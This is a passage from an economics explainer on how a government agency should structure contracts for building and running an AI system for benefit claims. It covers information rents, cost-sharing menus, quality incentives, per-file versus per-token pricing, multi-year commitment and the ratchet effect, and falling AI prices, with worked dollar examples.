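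S − (1 + λ)(C + t) + U = S − (1 + λ)[C + ψ(e)] − λU

Replacing t with U + ψ(e) gives the right-hand side. A dollar of vendor profit therefore costs society only λ, or 30 cents, because the dollar itself moves from taxpayers to the vendor's owners.

If the agency knew b, it would leave the vendor no profit and ask for full effort, meaning the level at which saving one more dollar would cost the vendor exactly a dollar. In symbols, ψ'(e) = 1, where ψ' is the marginal cost of effort.

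Now suppose that b can take two values. An efficient vendor has the low one and a weaker vendor has the high one, and the chance that the agency is dealing with an efficient vendor is v. The agency offers two contracts, each with a target for C and a fee for meeting it, and lets the vendor choose. The weaker vendor will sign if the fee covers its effort, so the agency pays it that much and no more. But an efficient vendor can sign the same contract. It can meet the target with less effort, because it starts from a lower cost, and it keeps the difference:

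Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − gap in b)

Here e is the effort the weaker vendor needs to meet the target. An efficient vendor will choose the contract meant for it only if that contract earns it at least Φ(e) in profit. Economists call this profit an *information rent* because the vendor earns it only when the agency knows less than the vendor does.

The agency has no reason to ask an efficient vendor for less than full effort, since a weaker vendor would lose money trying to imitate it. The weaker vendor's target is harder to set. The more effort it demands, the more effort an efficient vendor can save by imitation, and the larger the rent. Suppose that the agency tightens the target slightly. With probability 1 − v, the vendor is weak, and society gains the saving in cost minus the extra effort. With probability v, the vendor is efficient, and society pays λ on the extra rent. The best target balances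 the two:

(1 − v)(1 + λ)[1 − ψ'(e)] = vλΦ'(e)

and rearranging gives

ψ'(e) = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)] × [v/(1 − v)] × Φ'(e)

The subtracted term is positive, so a weaker vendor should work at less than full effort. The agency deliberately accepts some avoidable cost from a weaker vendor to pay less to an efficient one. An auditor who finds unnecessarily high costs in a government contract therefore cannot conclude that officials designed it badly, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out in *Jean Tirole* (2014), its review of this work for the Nobel prize.

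The efficient vendor's contract can be a plain fixed price, because a vendor that keeps all its savings will choose full effort without a target. The weaker vendor's contract shares costs. When b can take many values instead of two, the vendor announces an expected cost, and the buyer pays a set sum plus a share of any overrun (Laffont and Tirole 1988, summarizing their earlier result). A vendor that announces a lower cost bears more of any overrun, and only the most efficient vendor bears all of it.

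### The build phase in numbers

The agency's build can show how much this is worth. In units of $10 million, let b be 2.0 for an efficient vendor and 2.5 for a weaker one, with the two equally likely, and let ψ(e) be e²/2 and λ be 0.3. Full effort is then e = 1, which cuts expenses by $10 million and costs the vendor $5 million. At full effort, an efficient vendor needs $15 million ($10 million for expenses and $5 million for its effort), and a weaker one needs $20 million. The lowest single price both will accept is therefore $20 million, which gives an efficient vendor a $5 million profit.

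With these figures Φ(e) is e/2 − 1/8, so Φ'(e) is 0.5, and the formula gives

e = 1 − (0.3/1.3) × 1 × 0.5 = 0.885

The efficient vendor's rent is Φ(0.885) = 0.317, or about $3.2 million. Easing the weaker vendor's target by $1 million from the full-effort level shows why a softer target benefits the buyer. The weaker vendor's expenses rise by $1 million, but its effort costs it $950,000 less. The waste is therefore $50,000, while the efficient vendor's rent falls by $500,000.

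The agency would let the vendor choose between a fixed price of $18.2 million and a contract that reimburses expenses up to $16.2 million and pays a $3.9 million fee, which the vendor forfeits if its expenses exceed that limit. An efficient vendor takes the fixed price and keeps $3.2 million. A weaker vendor would lose $1.8 million at that price, so it chooses reimbursement and receives $20.1 million in total. The agency spends about $19.1 million on average. The table compares this menu with simpler offers and with what the agency could achieve if it knew which type of vendor it had.

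| What the agency offers | Paid to an efficient vendor | Paid to a weaker vendor | Average payment | Efficient vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right price for each, if it could tell them apart | $15.0m | $20.0m | $17.5m | $0 |
| One fixed price | $20.0m | $20.0m | $20.0m | $5.0m |
| A fixed price, or reimbursement up to a target | $18.2m | $20.1m | $19.1m | $3.2m |
| A fixed price, or a set sum plus 11.5% of expenses | $19.4m | $20.1m | $19.7m | $4.4m |
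| A fixed price of $15m, or full reimbursement | $15.0m | $25.0m | $20.0m | $0 |

The fourth row shows the kind of sharing that contract officers would find most familiar, with the vendor bearing 88.5 cents of each dollar. This arrangement does worse than a target because an efficient vendor that signed it could cut expenses below the weaker vendor's level and keep most of the savings. The agency therefore has to pay the efficient vendor more to choose the fixed price.

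The last row is a simpler menu that offers one fixed price or full reimbursement. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, William Rogerson showed in 2003 that such a menu can always capture at least three quarters of the surplus from the best possible scheme if effort costs follow a quadratic formula, as they do here, and vendors' types are spread evenly over a range. An and Zhang (2018) found in *Simple menus of cost-based contracts with monotone optimal effort* that it can perform very poorly when the best level of effort rises with a vendor's underlying cost and the menu gives only some vendors a reason to make any effort. With only two types, the offer in the table is a bad one because a weaker vendor takes the reimbursement, makes no effort and spends $25 million. The agency would do better to raise the fixed price to $20 million, which neither type would turn down for reimbursement.

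The best menu saves taxpayers about $880,000 on average, or 4 percent of the cost of the build. Most of that is profit that an efficient vendor no longer receives, so society gains only about $230,000. Rasmusen points out that a government might care only about taxpayers, depending on its politics. Such a government would lower the weaker vendor's effort target much further, to 0.5, and spend $18.75 million on average. But it would have to defend paying $21.25 million whenever the vendor turned out to be weak.

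The even odds are a guess, but a wrong guess would cost the buyer little. If the vendor is certain to be weak, the menu costs about $70,000 more than a single fixed price, and if it is certain to be efficient, the menu saves $1.8 million. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study the general problem of a regulator who has no odds and wants a policy that does "fairly well" whatever the firm is like.

Competitive bidding reduces the winner's profit more than refining the contract menu does. If competition among several vendors narrowed the cost gap between the two vendor types from $5 million to $2 million, a single fixed price would leave the winner at most $2 million in profit, and the best menu would leave $1.7 million. The menu would then save almost nothing. The Academy likewise concludes that auctions and comparisons with similar firms should lead governments toward higher-powered contracts.

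This reasoning assumes that both sides care only about average outcomes. A small integrator that could go bankrupt from one overrun will charge extra for a fixed price, which is a separate reason to share costs with it. But Anthropic or Google could easily absorb an overrun of $5 million.

The evidence from other industries fits the theory fairly well. Telephone companies under price caps, which resemble fixed prices, charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than companies whose regulators let them recover their costs. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the theory also predicts that efficient firms will choose the stronger incentives. In French public transport, Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimated in 2002 that cost-plus contracts were reducing welfare because operators did too little to cut costs, and that letting operators choose between a fixed price and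 reimbursement would raise welfare significantly. Some US regulators have offered companies such a choice. However, regulators of buses and telephones can usually inspect the companies' books.

### Vendors that keep their costs to themselves

The agency probably cannot measure C reliably. An AI company's engineers may serve several customers in a week, and the company decides how to divide their time in its accounts. Suppose an efficient vendor signs the cost-target contract, does the build for $10 million and charges another $6.2 million of unrelated work to the project. It would make about $5.1 million, so it would no longer choose the $18.2 million fixed price. The agency would then pay $20.1 million to either vendor, slightly more than if it had never offered a menu. Audits could prevent this, but they could easily cost more than the $230,000 that society stands to gain.

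Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, studied a government that never observes the firm's cost. It sets prices and subsidies based on the cost the firm reports, so it has to make honest reporting at least as profitable for the firm as lying. The firm cannot lower its cost through effort, so the model cannot be used to study cost overruns. The government can, however, buy less from a firm that reports a high cost, which reduces what a low-cost firm gains by making the same report.

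The agency can only choose what price to offer, not how much of the system to build, because half a connection to the benefits records is useless. An offer of $20 million will attract either type of vendor, while $15 million will attract only an efficient one and leave the agency with an even chance of having no system. With the same figures as before, the low offer is better only if the system is worth less than about $27.5 million to the public after running costs.

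The agency can buy the yearly service in different quantities. Suppose that each file costs the vendor either $1 or $5 to process, with equal odds, and that using the system is worth $10 a file on 1.2 million of the agency's files and $7 a file on the other 800,000. If the agency buys all 2 million at $5 each, it pays $10 million and a low-cost vendor makes $8 million. It could instead let the vendor choose between processing 1.2 million files for $6 million and 2 million files for $6.8 million. A high-cost vendor picks the smaller job and breaks even. A low-cost vendor makes $4.8 million either way, so a small extra payment is enough to get it to take the larger job. Compared with buying all 2 million files at $5 each, the agency gives up $1.6 million in net value when the vendor's cost is high and saves about $3.2 million when it is low. This amounts to a bulk discount, with a price of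 $5 a file for the small order and $3.40 for the large one, and the agency can offer it without seeing the vendor's invoices.

A government buyer often cannot set lump sums like these because it orders from a list of unit prices. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) derives conditions under which a price cap is the best option for a regulator that cannot use lump sums, and shows that in other cases it can be best to set terms that high-cost firms will refuse. The General Services Administration's schedule works much like a cap, since an agency ordering from it can ask for a discount but does not pay more than the listed price.

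In the basic model, a vendor that turns the agency down earns nothing elsewhere. *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) finds that when vendors could sell in a private market instead, whether a menu of cost-sharing contracts can still achieve the best result depends on how those outside profits vary with the vendor's efficiency. If an efficient vendor could earn $5 million in profit from private customers with the same engineers, it would refuse anything under $20 million, and the menu would save the agency nothing. The leading AI companies are probably close to that position, since private customers compete for the same engineers and chips.

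A fixed price is therefore the better choice for a build by one of those companies if the agency can say in advance what it wants, and the agency should focus on getting several bids. Cost sharing suits an integrator whose main expense is labor and whose accounting systems already satisfy government auditors.

### What a fixed price does to quality

A vendor on a fixed price gains from every cost it cuts, even when the cut lowers quality. If the contract can specify quality and a court can check it, this does no harm, because the vendor has to cut costs in other ways. But the vendor can still profit by lowering any aspect of quality that the contract cannot specify.

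Laffont and Tirole analyze this problem in *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries* (1991), and a chapter of their 1993 book has the main result, which depends on when buyers discover the quality. If buyers learn it only by using the product, a government that cares a great deal about quality should weaken the vendor's incentive to cut costs. If they can judge it before buying, sales measure quality, so the government can reward sales and keep strong cost incentives. A drafting assistant that staff may use or ignore is a little like the second kind of product, although people also keep using tools that make mistakes. AI used for benefit decisions belongs to the first kind, since a wrong decision may be discovered only months later, when the claimant appeals.

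Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of an employee's output, because rewarding the work it can measure draws effort away from the work it cannot. A fixed price has the opposite effect from a fixed wage, because a contractor keeps whatever it saves by letting quality slip, while an employee on a fixed wage saves nothing by doing so. Cost reimbursement is the contract that most resembles a fixed wage.

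Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) examines whether a government should use a contractor at all. The manager of a service, such as a prison, can look for ways to cut costs, which also lower quality, and for ways to improve the service. The contract is too vague to rule out either. A private contractor can cut costs without approval, but it gets paid for an improvement only if the government agrees to a new price, and the paper assumes that the two sides split the gain equally.

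Suppose the agency's vendor could spend $200,000 on engineering to shorten the system's reasoning. This would save the vendor $1 million in computing but cause extra mistakes that the agency would spend $900,000 fixing. The vendor would make $800,000 from the change, so it goes ahead, although the two sides together lose $100,000. Suppose the vendor could also spend $1.2 million on an improvement worth $2 million to the agency. It expects to receive only $1 million of that value, so it doesn't make the improvement. Hart and colleagues proved that, in general, contractors put too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality.

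Government employees would need permission for either change, so the harmful one would be less likely to go through. But they have even less reason to look for improvements, because the government can replace them and keep part of the benefit of their ideas. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out is better when cutting costs does little damage to quality. In-house work is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings, provided that improvements matter little or public employees have good reasons to make them. The model accounts for what they regard as the basic facts, that private contractors are usually cheaper and may provide better or worse quality.

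An agency could do much of this work itself by running a model whose weights anyone can download. The argument for buying the service instead is strong, because a government team could not keep up with the leading AI companies' improvements. The argument is weaker for the controls that decide which staff and software may open a claimant's records. These controls leave little room for innovation, and a vendor could do great damage by skimping on them to save a little money. The agency should therefore run them itself, even if the vendor would do it for less.

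The quarterly test makes a fixed fee safer for answer quality than these theories imply, but a vendor could stop looking for intruders and still pass every time.

### Work that will change after signing

The agency also has to consider how fully it can specify the build in advance. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) draws on private construction, where projects often change partway through. A more complete design reduces later changes but costs more, especially for a complex project. Under a fixed price, the buyer has to negotiate each change with a builder who is already on site, whereas under cost-plus terms the buyer asks for the change and pays what it costs. Bajari and Tadelis show that buyers should therefore prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects, even though these weaken the builder's incentive to keep costs down.

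If the agency reimbursed all costs, neither vendor would try to save money, and the build would cost $20 million or $25 million, depending on the vendor. The average of $22.5 million is $2.5 million more than the single fixed price. So the agency should prefer reimbursement if it expects changes to add more than $2.5 million to a fixed-price build through higher charges, delays and arguments. An increase of that size would not be surprising in a project that depends on old databases. But this rough calculation assumes the vendor reports its costs accurately. Reimbursement would look worse if the vendor padded them.

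Bajari and Tadelis's theory would predict the Navy's cost-plus contract for aircraft testing, but not the Pentagon's fixed-amount agreement with OpenAI, because a prototype meant to improve military decisions is very hard to specify. The Pentagon limited the risk of a fixed amount by committing little money at signing and adding deliverables through later amendments, so it never had to price the whole project at once.

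The benefits agency could combine the two approaches. It might pay for the first few months by the hour, up to $4 million, while engineers find out what the old databases contain and which rules caseworkers know but have never written down. It would then fix a price of about $16 million for the rest of the build, including the $5 million that depends on the acceptance test. Hours are easier to check than an AI company's total costs, particularly if the engineers work in the agency's offices. The agency should also own the written findings from those months. Otherwise no other vendor could bid on the rest, and the first vendor would have little reason to offer a low price.

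### Paying by the user, the token or the finished file

Once the system is running, the unit of payment has much the same effect as the choice between a fixed price and shared costs. The agency could pay its $12 million a year as a flat fee, as $200 a month for each of 5,000 caseworkers, as $30 per million tokens (if each file takes about 200,000 tokens), or as $6 for each finished file. All four cost the same if everything goes as planned. The table shows what the agency would pay under each in a year when something goes differently.

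| | As planned | 2.5 million files | Each file takes 30% more tokens | Staff use the system for only half the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $12.0m | $12.0m | $12.0m | $12.0m |
| Per user | $12.0m | $12.0m | $12.0m | $12.0m |
| Per token | $12.0m | $15.0m | $15.6m | $6.0m |
| Per finished file | $12.0m | $15.0m | $12.0m | $6.0m |

Paying per user is easy to budget for and leaves the vendor with the cost of heavy use. The agency bears the risk that caseworkers ignore the tool, because it pays for their accounts until it cancels them. The vendor profits most by selling many accounts to people who seldom log in, and it is tempted to limit people who use the system all day, slow their service or switch them to a cheaper model. A large agency with thousands of occasional users may still find this a fair bargain, since heavy and light use average out.

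Payment per token puts almost all the risk on the agency. The bill rises if a recession brings in more claims or a new model reasons at greater length. The vendor gains by making each token cheaper to produce, but it has no reason to use fewer tokens and earns more from longer answers. US law has long forbidden contracts that pay a contractor its costs plus a percentage of those costs, because the contractor profits by spending more. A price per token is legal because the parties fix the rate in advance, but it gives the vendor a similar incentive to use more tokens. The agency can limit the tokens it will pay for on each file, although a vendor near the limit may then cut short its work on the hardest files.

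The agency controls part of the token count. If its software sends a claimant's entire history with every question, the agency should pay for the waste, which will lead it to fix the software sooner. Paying by the token also suits a trial period, when nobody knows how much staff will use the system. OpenAI's discounts for governments make such a trial cheap, but without a monthly fee an agency's whole bill depends on how much its staff use the system and how many tokens each answer takes.

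Payment per finished file moves the token risk to the vendor, which decides how long the model works on each one. The vendor is then tempted to finish files too quickly and avoid the difficult ones. Hart and colleagues raise a similar worry that private schools would find ways to turn away children who are expensive to teach. Suppose a simple file costs the vendor $2, a hard one costs $15, and one file in five is hard. If the vendor finishes all 2 million files at $6 each, it makes $2.8 million. If it returns every hard file to the caseworkers as too complicated for the system, it makes $6.4 million, and the agency pays staff to do the work it most wanted help with.

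Separate prices remove most of that temptation. If the agency paid $3 for a simple file and $18 for a hard one, it would still pay $12 million for the expected mix, and the vendor would make more from a hard file than from a simple one. The agency's own software should decide which files are hard before the vendor sees them, because the vendor would gain by calling simple files hard. The contract also needs a definition of "finished" that the vendor cannot stretch. A file might count as finished when a caseworker has signed the decision, with no payment if the agency has to reopen it within 90 days because of the system's mistake.

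Of the four, payment per file comes closest to giving each side the risks it can control. The agency and the state of the economy determine how many files there are, and the vendor determines how much computing goes into each. A flat fee works nearly as well if the number of files stays close to 2 million, and a budget office will prefer it. The agency could therefore keep its flat $12 million fee and adjust it by $6 for each file beyond 10 percent above or below the plan. In a year with 2.5 million files, it would pay $13.8 million.

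## Deciding how long to commit

The agency expects to pay $12 million a year for the service and has to decide how long to commit. It could sign for all three years, sign a new contract each year, or buy one year with options for the other two. A three-year contract commits both sides, while one-year contracts commit neither beyond the current year. Options commit only the vendor, which has to provide the service at the agreed price if the agency asks.

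The right to renew at a fixed price is worth money, so vendors charge for it. Suppose an equivalent service will cost either $6 million or $14 million next year, with equal odds. An option to renew at $12 million then saves the agency $2 million half of the time, or $1 million on average, and a vendor that expects the same prices will try to add about that much to its first-year fee. If the price falls to $6 million, the agency can decline the option and buy elsewhere, as long as moving the work costs less than the $6 million difference.

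The two sides also learn about each other while a contract runs. Economists have worked out that the buyer often does best by promising not to use what it learns.

### Offering the same terms every year

The earlier example of a vendor whose cost per file is either $1 or $5 shows why. For a single year, the agency offered the vendor a small order of 1.2 million files for $6 million or a large order of all 2 million for $6.8 million. A high-cost vendor takes the small order and breaks even, and a low-cost vendor takes the large one and makes $4.8 million. The first 1.2 million files are worth $10 each to the agency and the rest $7 each, so the agency gains $6 million from a high-cost vendor and $10.8 million from a low-cost one, or $8.4 million on average if the two are equally likely.

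David Baron and David Besanko showed in 1984 that a buyer that can commit for the whole relationship should repeat its best one-year terms, as long as the vendor's cost stays the same. Laffont and Tirole (1988) start from this result in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*. In a two-year contract, the agency would offer the same two orders in both years and net $16.8 million on average.

The hard part is keeping the promise, because the agency knows the vendor's cost once the vendor has chosen an order. It could offer a low-cost vendor $2 million for the second year instead of $6.8 million and still cover the vendor's costs. It could also buy the remaining 800,000 files from a high-cost vendor at $5 each and gain $1.6 million, because they are worth $7 each. The agency has to pass up both deals, because vendors that expected them would choose differently in the first year.

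Governments find long-term promises especially hard to keep. Laffont and Tirole point out that one administration cannot bind the next, that contracts are costly to write, and that nobody can foresee every contingency. The US Congress also funds most of an agency's running costs one year at a time.

### One-year contracts and the ratchet effect

Now suppose the agency makes a new offer each year. A low-cost vendor that takes the large order in the first year makes $4.8 million. The agency then knows the vendor's cost and offers $2 million for the second year, which leaves the vendor no profit. If the vendor takes the small order instead, it also makes $4.8 million in the first year, and the agency may believe that the vendor's costs are high. If the agency were sure of this, it would buy all 2 million files at $5 each in the second year, and the vendor would make another $8 million.

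A low-cost vendor therefore has good reason to imitate a high-cost one. This is the *ratchet effect*: a vendor hides good performance because showing it would lead the buyer to set harsher terms next time. Laffont and Tirole repeat a colleague's story about Levi's garment workers who hid finished clothes to avoid looking too productive. Managers in centrally planned economies faced the same problem because planners based new targets on past output. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole gave the first formal analysis in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. They found that a planner may benefit from accepting some early inefficiency if this gets firms to reveal more about themselves.

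No price for the large order would attract a low-cost vendor and keep a high-cost vendor away. Taking the large order reveals a low-cost vendor's costs and loses it $8 million of second-year profit, so the agency would have to raise the price from $6.8 million to $14.8 million. But a high-cost vendor can process all 2 million files for $10 million, so at that price it would also take the large order, make $4.8 million, and turn down the $2 million offer for the second year. Economists call this strategy "take the money and run". A high-cost vendor stays away only if the price is below $10 million, and a low-cost vendor would still want $10 million even if the agency reduced the small order to zero.

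Laffont and Tirole proved a more general result for a buyer who can read the vendor's accounts. If the vendor's underlying cost can lie anywhere in a range, no first-period contract will make every type of vendor reveal that cost. A vendor that pretends to be slightly less efficient than it is loses almost nothing this year, because a small step away from its best choice barely lowers its profit. Next year its profit rises in proportion to the pretense. If only a few cost levels are possible, the buyer may be able to sort the vendors, but the contracts it has to offer become more extreme as the number of levels grows.

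In the example, the agency does best by learning nothing in the first year. It buys all 2 million files at $5 each, whichever type of vendor it has, and gains $7.6 million. In the second year, when no later contract is at stake, it offers the two orders and gains $8.4 million on average. The total of $16 million is $800,000 less than with full commitment. Offering the two orders in the first year as well would be worse, because both types of vendor would take the small one.

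In Laffont and Tirole's model, a buyer who wants to avoid sorting vendors gives them all the same cost target. Efficient firms meet it with little effort, while the least efficient have to work harder than would be ideal. Laffont and Tirole conclude that a buyer who cannot commit can offer only low-powered incentives. Bhaskar and Mailath study the ratchet effect when a technology is new and both sides are still learning how well it works, as with AI. They find that in a very long relationship it is never best to keep incentives strong enough to sustain constant effort.

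The ratchet effect could also undermine the agency's quality test. Under the sliding payment, the vendor earns an extra $60,000 a quarter for each percentage point of accuracy above 90. If it keeps accuracy at 92 percent, it earns an extra $480,000 a year, or $1.44 million over three years. But if the agency responds by raising the standard to 92 percent for the option years, the vendor earns only the first $480,000 and loses money on an improvement that cost $700,000. The agency should therefore set the standard for every option year in the original contract. It will sometimes pay a bonus for accuracy that the vendor would have delivered anyway, but otherwise the vendor would stop at 90 percent.

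A vendor with other customers has a reason to look good, which works against the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole contrast their model with one by Bengt Holmström, in which people try to prove that they are efficient because a competitive market pays more to those who have performed well. AI companies advertise their test scores and price cuts, so they are unlikely to hold back quality to mislead one agency. But they do not advertise what it costs them to process a file, which is the fact an agency could use against them at renewal.

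The buyer can also protect the vendor's savings by not learning its costs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a regulator may try to commit to reviewing a price cap only rarely, so that the firm keeps what it saves in the meantime. If the firm doubts that commitment, it will expect any saving to bring a tighter cap and will not bother to cut costs. An agency that pays a flat fee and has no right to audit the vendor's costs can promise more convincingly to leave the fee alone than one that audits them. The lack of cost data that makes it hard to judge an AI company's price at signing therefore has some value later in the contract.

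### Long contracts that both sides can reopen

The agency could instead sign for two years and allow changes only when both sides agree. A low-cost vendor would then refuse the $2 million offer, but the two sides could still make changes that benefit both.

Suppose a high-cost vendor took the small order for two years. After the first year, both sides know that the vendor could process the other 800,000 files for $5 each and that the agency values them at $7 each. The agency proposes adding them to the contract at $5, and the vendor has no reason to refuse. The agency had kept the order small only to discourage a low-cost vendor from posing as a high-cost one, and by then the vendor has already chosen its contract.

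A low-cost vendor can foresee this. If it takes the small order, it makes $4.8 million each year plus $4 on each of the 800,000 files added in the second, for a total of $12.8 million. It would make only $9.6 million by taking the large order in both years, so the agency has to pay it $3.2 million more over the two years to keep it from imitating a high-cost vendor. The extra files from a high-cost vendor are worth $1.6 million to the agency. If the two types of vendor are equally likely, the agency loses $800,000 on average by being free to renegotiate.

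| How the agency buys two years of service | Agency's average gain | Low-cost vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year contract that nobody reopens | $16.8m | $9.6m |
| Two-year contract that both sides may reopen | $16.0m | $12.8m |
| One-year contracts, buying every file at $5 in the first year | $16.0m | $12.8m |
| One-year contracts, offering the choice of orders in both years | $14.4m | $9.6m |

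*Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (Dewatripont, 1989) finds the same problem in labor contracts, where the information a contract reveals creates opportunities to rewrite it. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) gives the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier without the test. But if the pupils expect the teacher to cancel it, they will not study. If both parties could foresee everything, the freedom to renegotiate could only hurt them, because they could have written any useful change into the original contract.

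Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, worked out the best contract of this kind for a government buyer. A long contract lets the buyer commit to a low-cost vendor's second-year profit instead of paying it all in the first year. If the buyer paid it all in the first year, a high-cost vendor could gain by taking the money and leaving. The buyer may still want to learn the vendor's costs slowly. If later years matter enough, it offers a long fixed-price contract alongside a one-year contract with weaker incentives. A high-cost vendor always takes the short contract and a low-cost vendor sometimes does, so a buyer whose vendor picks it cannot be sure that the vendor's costs are high.

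In the example, sorting the vendors early costs more when the later stage is longer. Over two years, the agency loses $800,000 whether it sorts them in the first year and then renegotiates, or buys every file at $5 in the first year and sorts them in the second. If the second stage lasted two years and nobody reopened its terms, sorting at the start would cost $1.6 million, while waiting a year would still cost $800,000. An agency with one base year and two option years is in this position.

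Dewatripont and Maskin also find that inflexibility can be valuable, because nobody will renegotiate a term that nobody can change. If the agency had given permanent jobs to the caseworkers who handle the other 800,000 files, adding those files to the contract would save it little, and a low-cost vendor would know that. But the agency would be just as inflexible if the law changed and claims doubled. The legal limits on changing a government contract without a new competition may have a similar effect.

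Weak commitment also causes losses in real contracts, although not always for the buyer. In *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation*, Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort (2013) fitted a model of this kind to French urban transport contracts, which were either fixed-price or cost-plus. Subsidies were higher after a cost-plus contract than after a fixed-price one. They estimate that stronger commitment would bring significant gains, mostly to the bus and tram operators. In the example above, the agency gains from commitment and a low-cost vendor loses, so a government cannot tell from the theory alone which side would benefit.

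These losses also depend on the vendor's cost staying the same from year to year. If the cost is drawn afresh each year, Baron and Besanko's result changes, and all the inefficiency falls in the first year, because at signing the vendor knows no more than the buyer about costs in later years. Battaglini, in *Optimality and Renegotiation in Dynamic Contracting*, studied the cases in between, where costs may change by chance. He found that the best contract can survive renegotiation even when this year's cost is a good guide to next year's, and that offering the vendor a menu is always worthwhile. AI costs change so fast that the ratchet effect probably does less harm than it would with a bus company, although a company that runs its models more cheaply than its rivals this year may well do so next year too.

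### What coal and jet engine contracts show

Economists who study actual contracts have paid more attention to relationship-specific investment. The usual example is a power station built beside a coal mine, which loses much of its value if the mine stops supplying it. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and US electric utilities and found strong support for the prediction that buyers and sellers agree to longer contracts when these investments matter more.

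His result shows an association, and causation could partly run the other way, because companies that already plan to deal with each other for decades are more willing to build beside each other. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, tried to separate the two directions using the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, which changed the coal that US utilities wanted to buy for reasons unrelated to their contracts. Kacker compared how different utilities' buying changed after the law and also found wide support for the theory.

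The benefits agency's specific investment is the $20 million build, which it pays for itself, so it needs assurance that the vendor will keep serving it at an acceptable price for at least three years. The vendor has already received its $20 million and needs much less protection. By Joskow's reasoning, the vendor should make the longer commitment, which option years achieve. If the vendor instead built the system at its own expense and charged about $18.7 million a year to recover the cost, it would need the agency to commit to three years or pay compensation for leaving early.

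Besides the contract's length, the buyer must decide how firmly to fix the price for later years. For *Relational Contract*, Reynolds (1989) read every contract at an Air Force office for one type of aircraft engine, which two companies made. The 13 contracts gave him 44 observations. He ranked their pricing terms from the loosest, in which the parties shared overruns and agreed to renegotiate the targets later, to a firm fixed price. The parties set looser terms when the work lay further in the future and when the technology was more uncertain, which he measured by the number of proposed engineering changes. They set tighter terms when the contractor had a worse record of litigation.

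The sample is small, and two companies are too few to show much about reputation, but Reynolds got similar results from several statistical methods. He and his supervisor developed the argument further in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (Crocker and Reynolds, 1993). A more complete contract leaves less room for either side to exploit the other later, but it costs more to write. They argue that parties leave contracts incomplete on purpose, and that an outsider can partly predict how incomplete from the kind of work and the companies involved.

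Frontier AI is as uncertain as a new jet engine was, and the third year of service is a long way off when the parties sign. By this reasoning, the agency should leave some of the later price open. Many of the engine contracts did so with a *not-to-exceed price*, which set a ceiling in advance and left the parties to negotiate a firm price at or below it when the work came closer. Such a ceiling would protect the agency from a vendor that raises its price once the $20 million is spent.

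### When the price of AI falls during the contract

Falling prices are also a danger in a long commitment. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

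If the cost of the agency's service fell at that rate and its fee fell equally, the agency would pay $12 million in the first year, about $920,000 in the second and $71,000 in the third, for a total of about $13 million. With a frozen price it would pay $36 million, and the difference would go to the vendor. If the vendor spent $5 a file in the first year and its costs fell 13-fold a year, its annual profit would rise from $2 million to about $11.2 million and then $11.9 million, only by keeping up with the industry.

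But the 13-fold estimate is for work of a fixed quality, and agencies rarely want the same quality for years. If the agency moves half of its work to the newest model every year, and each new model launches at about the same price as the last, that half costs $6 million a year. The other half follows the falling price and costs about $6.5 million over three years. The three-year total is about $24.5 million. Many customers upgrade this way, which helps explain why AI companies spend more even as AI of a fixed quality gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

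Estimates of how fast prices fall also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI finding that prices fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. The table shows the agency's three-year bill under the slowest of these estimates and under Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, for different shares of work that need the newest model.

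| Share of spending on the newest model | Price of the rest falls 3.2-fold a year | Price of the rest falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16.9m | $13.0m |
| 20% | $20.7m | $17.6m |
| 50% | $26.4m | $24.5m |
| 80% | $32.2m | $31.4m |
| All | $36.0m | $36.0m |

If the price falls quickly, the share of spending on the newest model affects the bill much more than the exact rate of the fall. At a 50 percent share, the two estimates differ by less than $2 million, because even the slower fall removes most of the cost of the older work by the third year. Each additional 10 percent of spending on the newest model adds about $2.3 million at the 13-fold rate.

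The agency can estimate its own share. In the earlier example, it paid $3 for each simple file and $18 for each hard one, and one file in five was hard. Simple files accounted for $4.8 million of the $12 million fee and hard ones for $7.2 million. If a model that is good enough for simple files today stays good enough, the agency never needs to move those files to a newer one. If it wants the best available model for hard files, where most mistakes happen, it will spend 60 percent of its budget on the newest model although only 20 percent of its files need it. The three-year bill would be about $26.8 million.

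The actual bill could be higher or lower than this. It could be higher because part of the fee pays for support staff, security and hosting on government-approved computers, none of which gets 13 times cheaper in a year. The newest models may also reason longer and use more tokens on each file, and the vendor may retire the older model that handled the simple files well. The bill could be lower because the agency may not need the newest model even for hard files. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best openly available models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that pattern continues, today's best performance will be cheap before a three-year contract ends.

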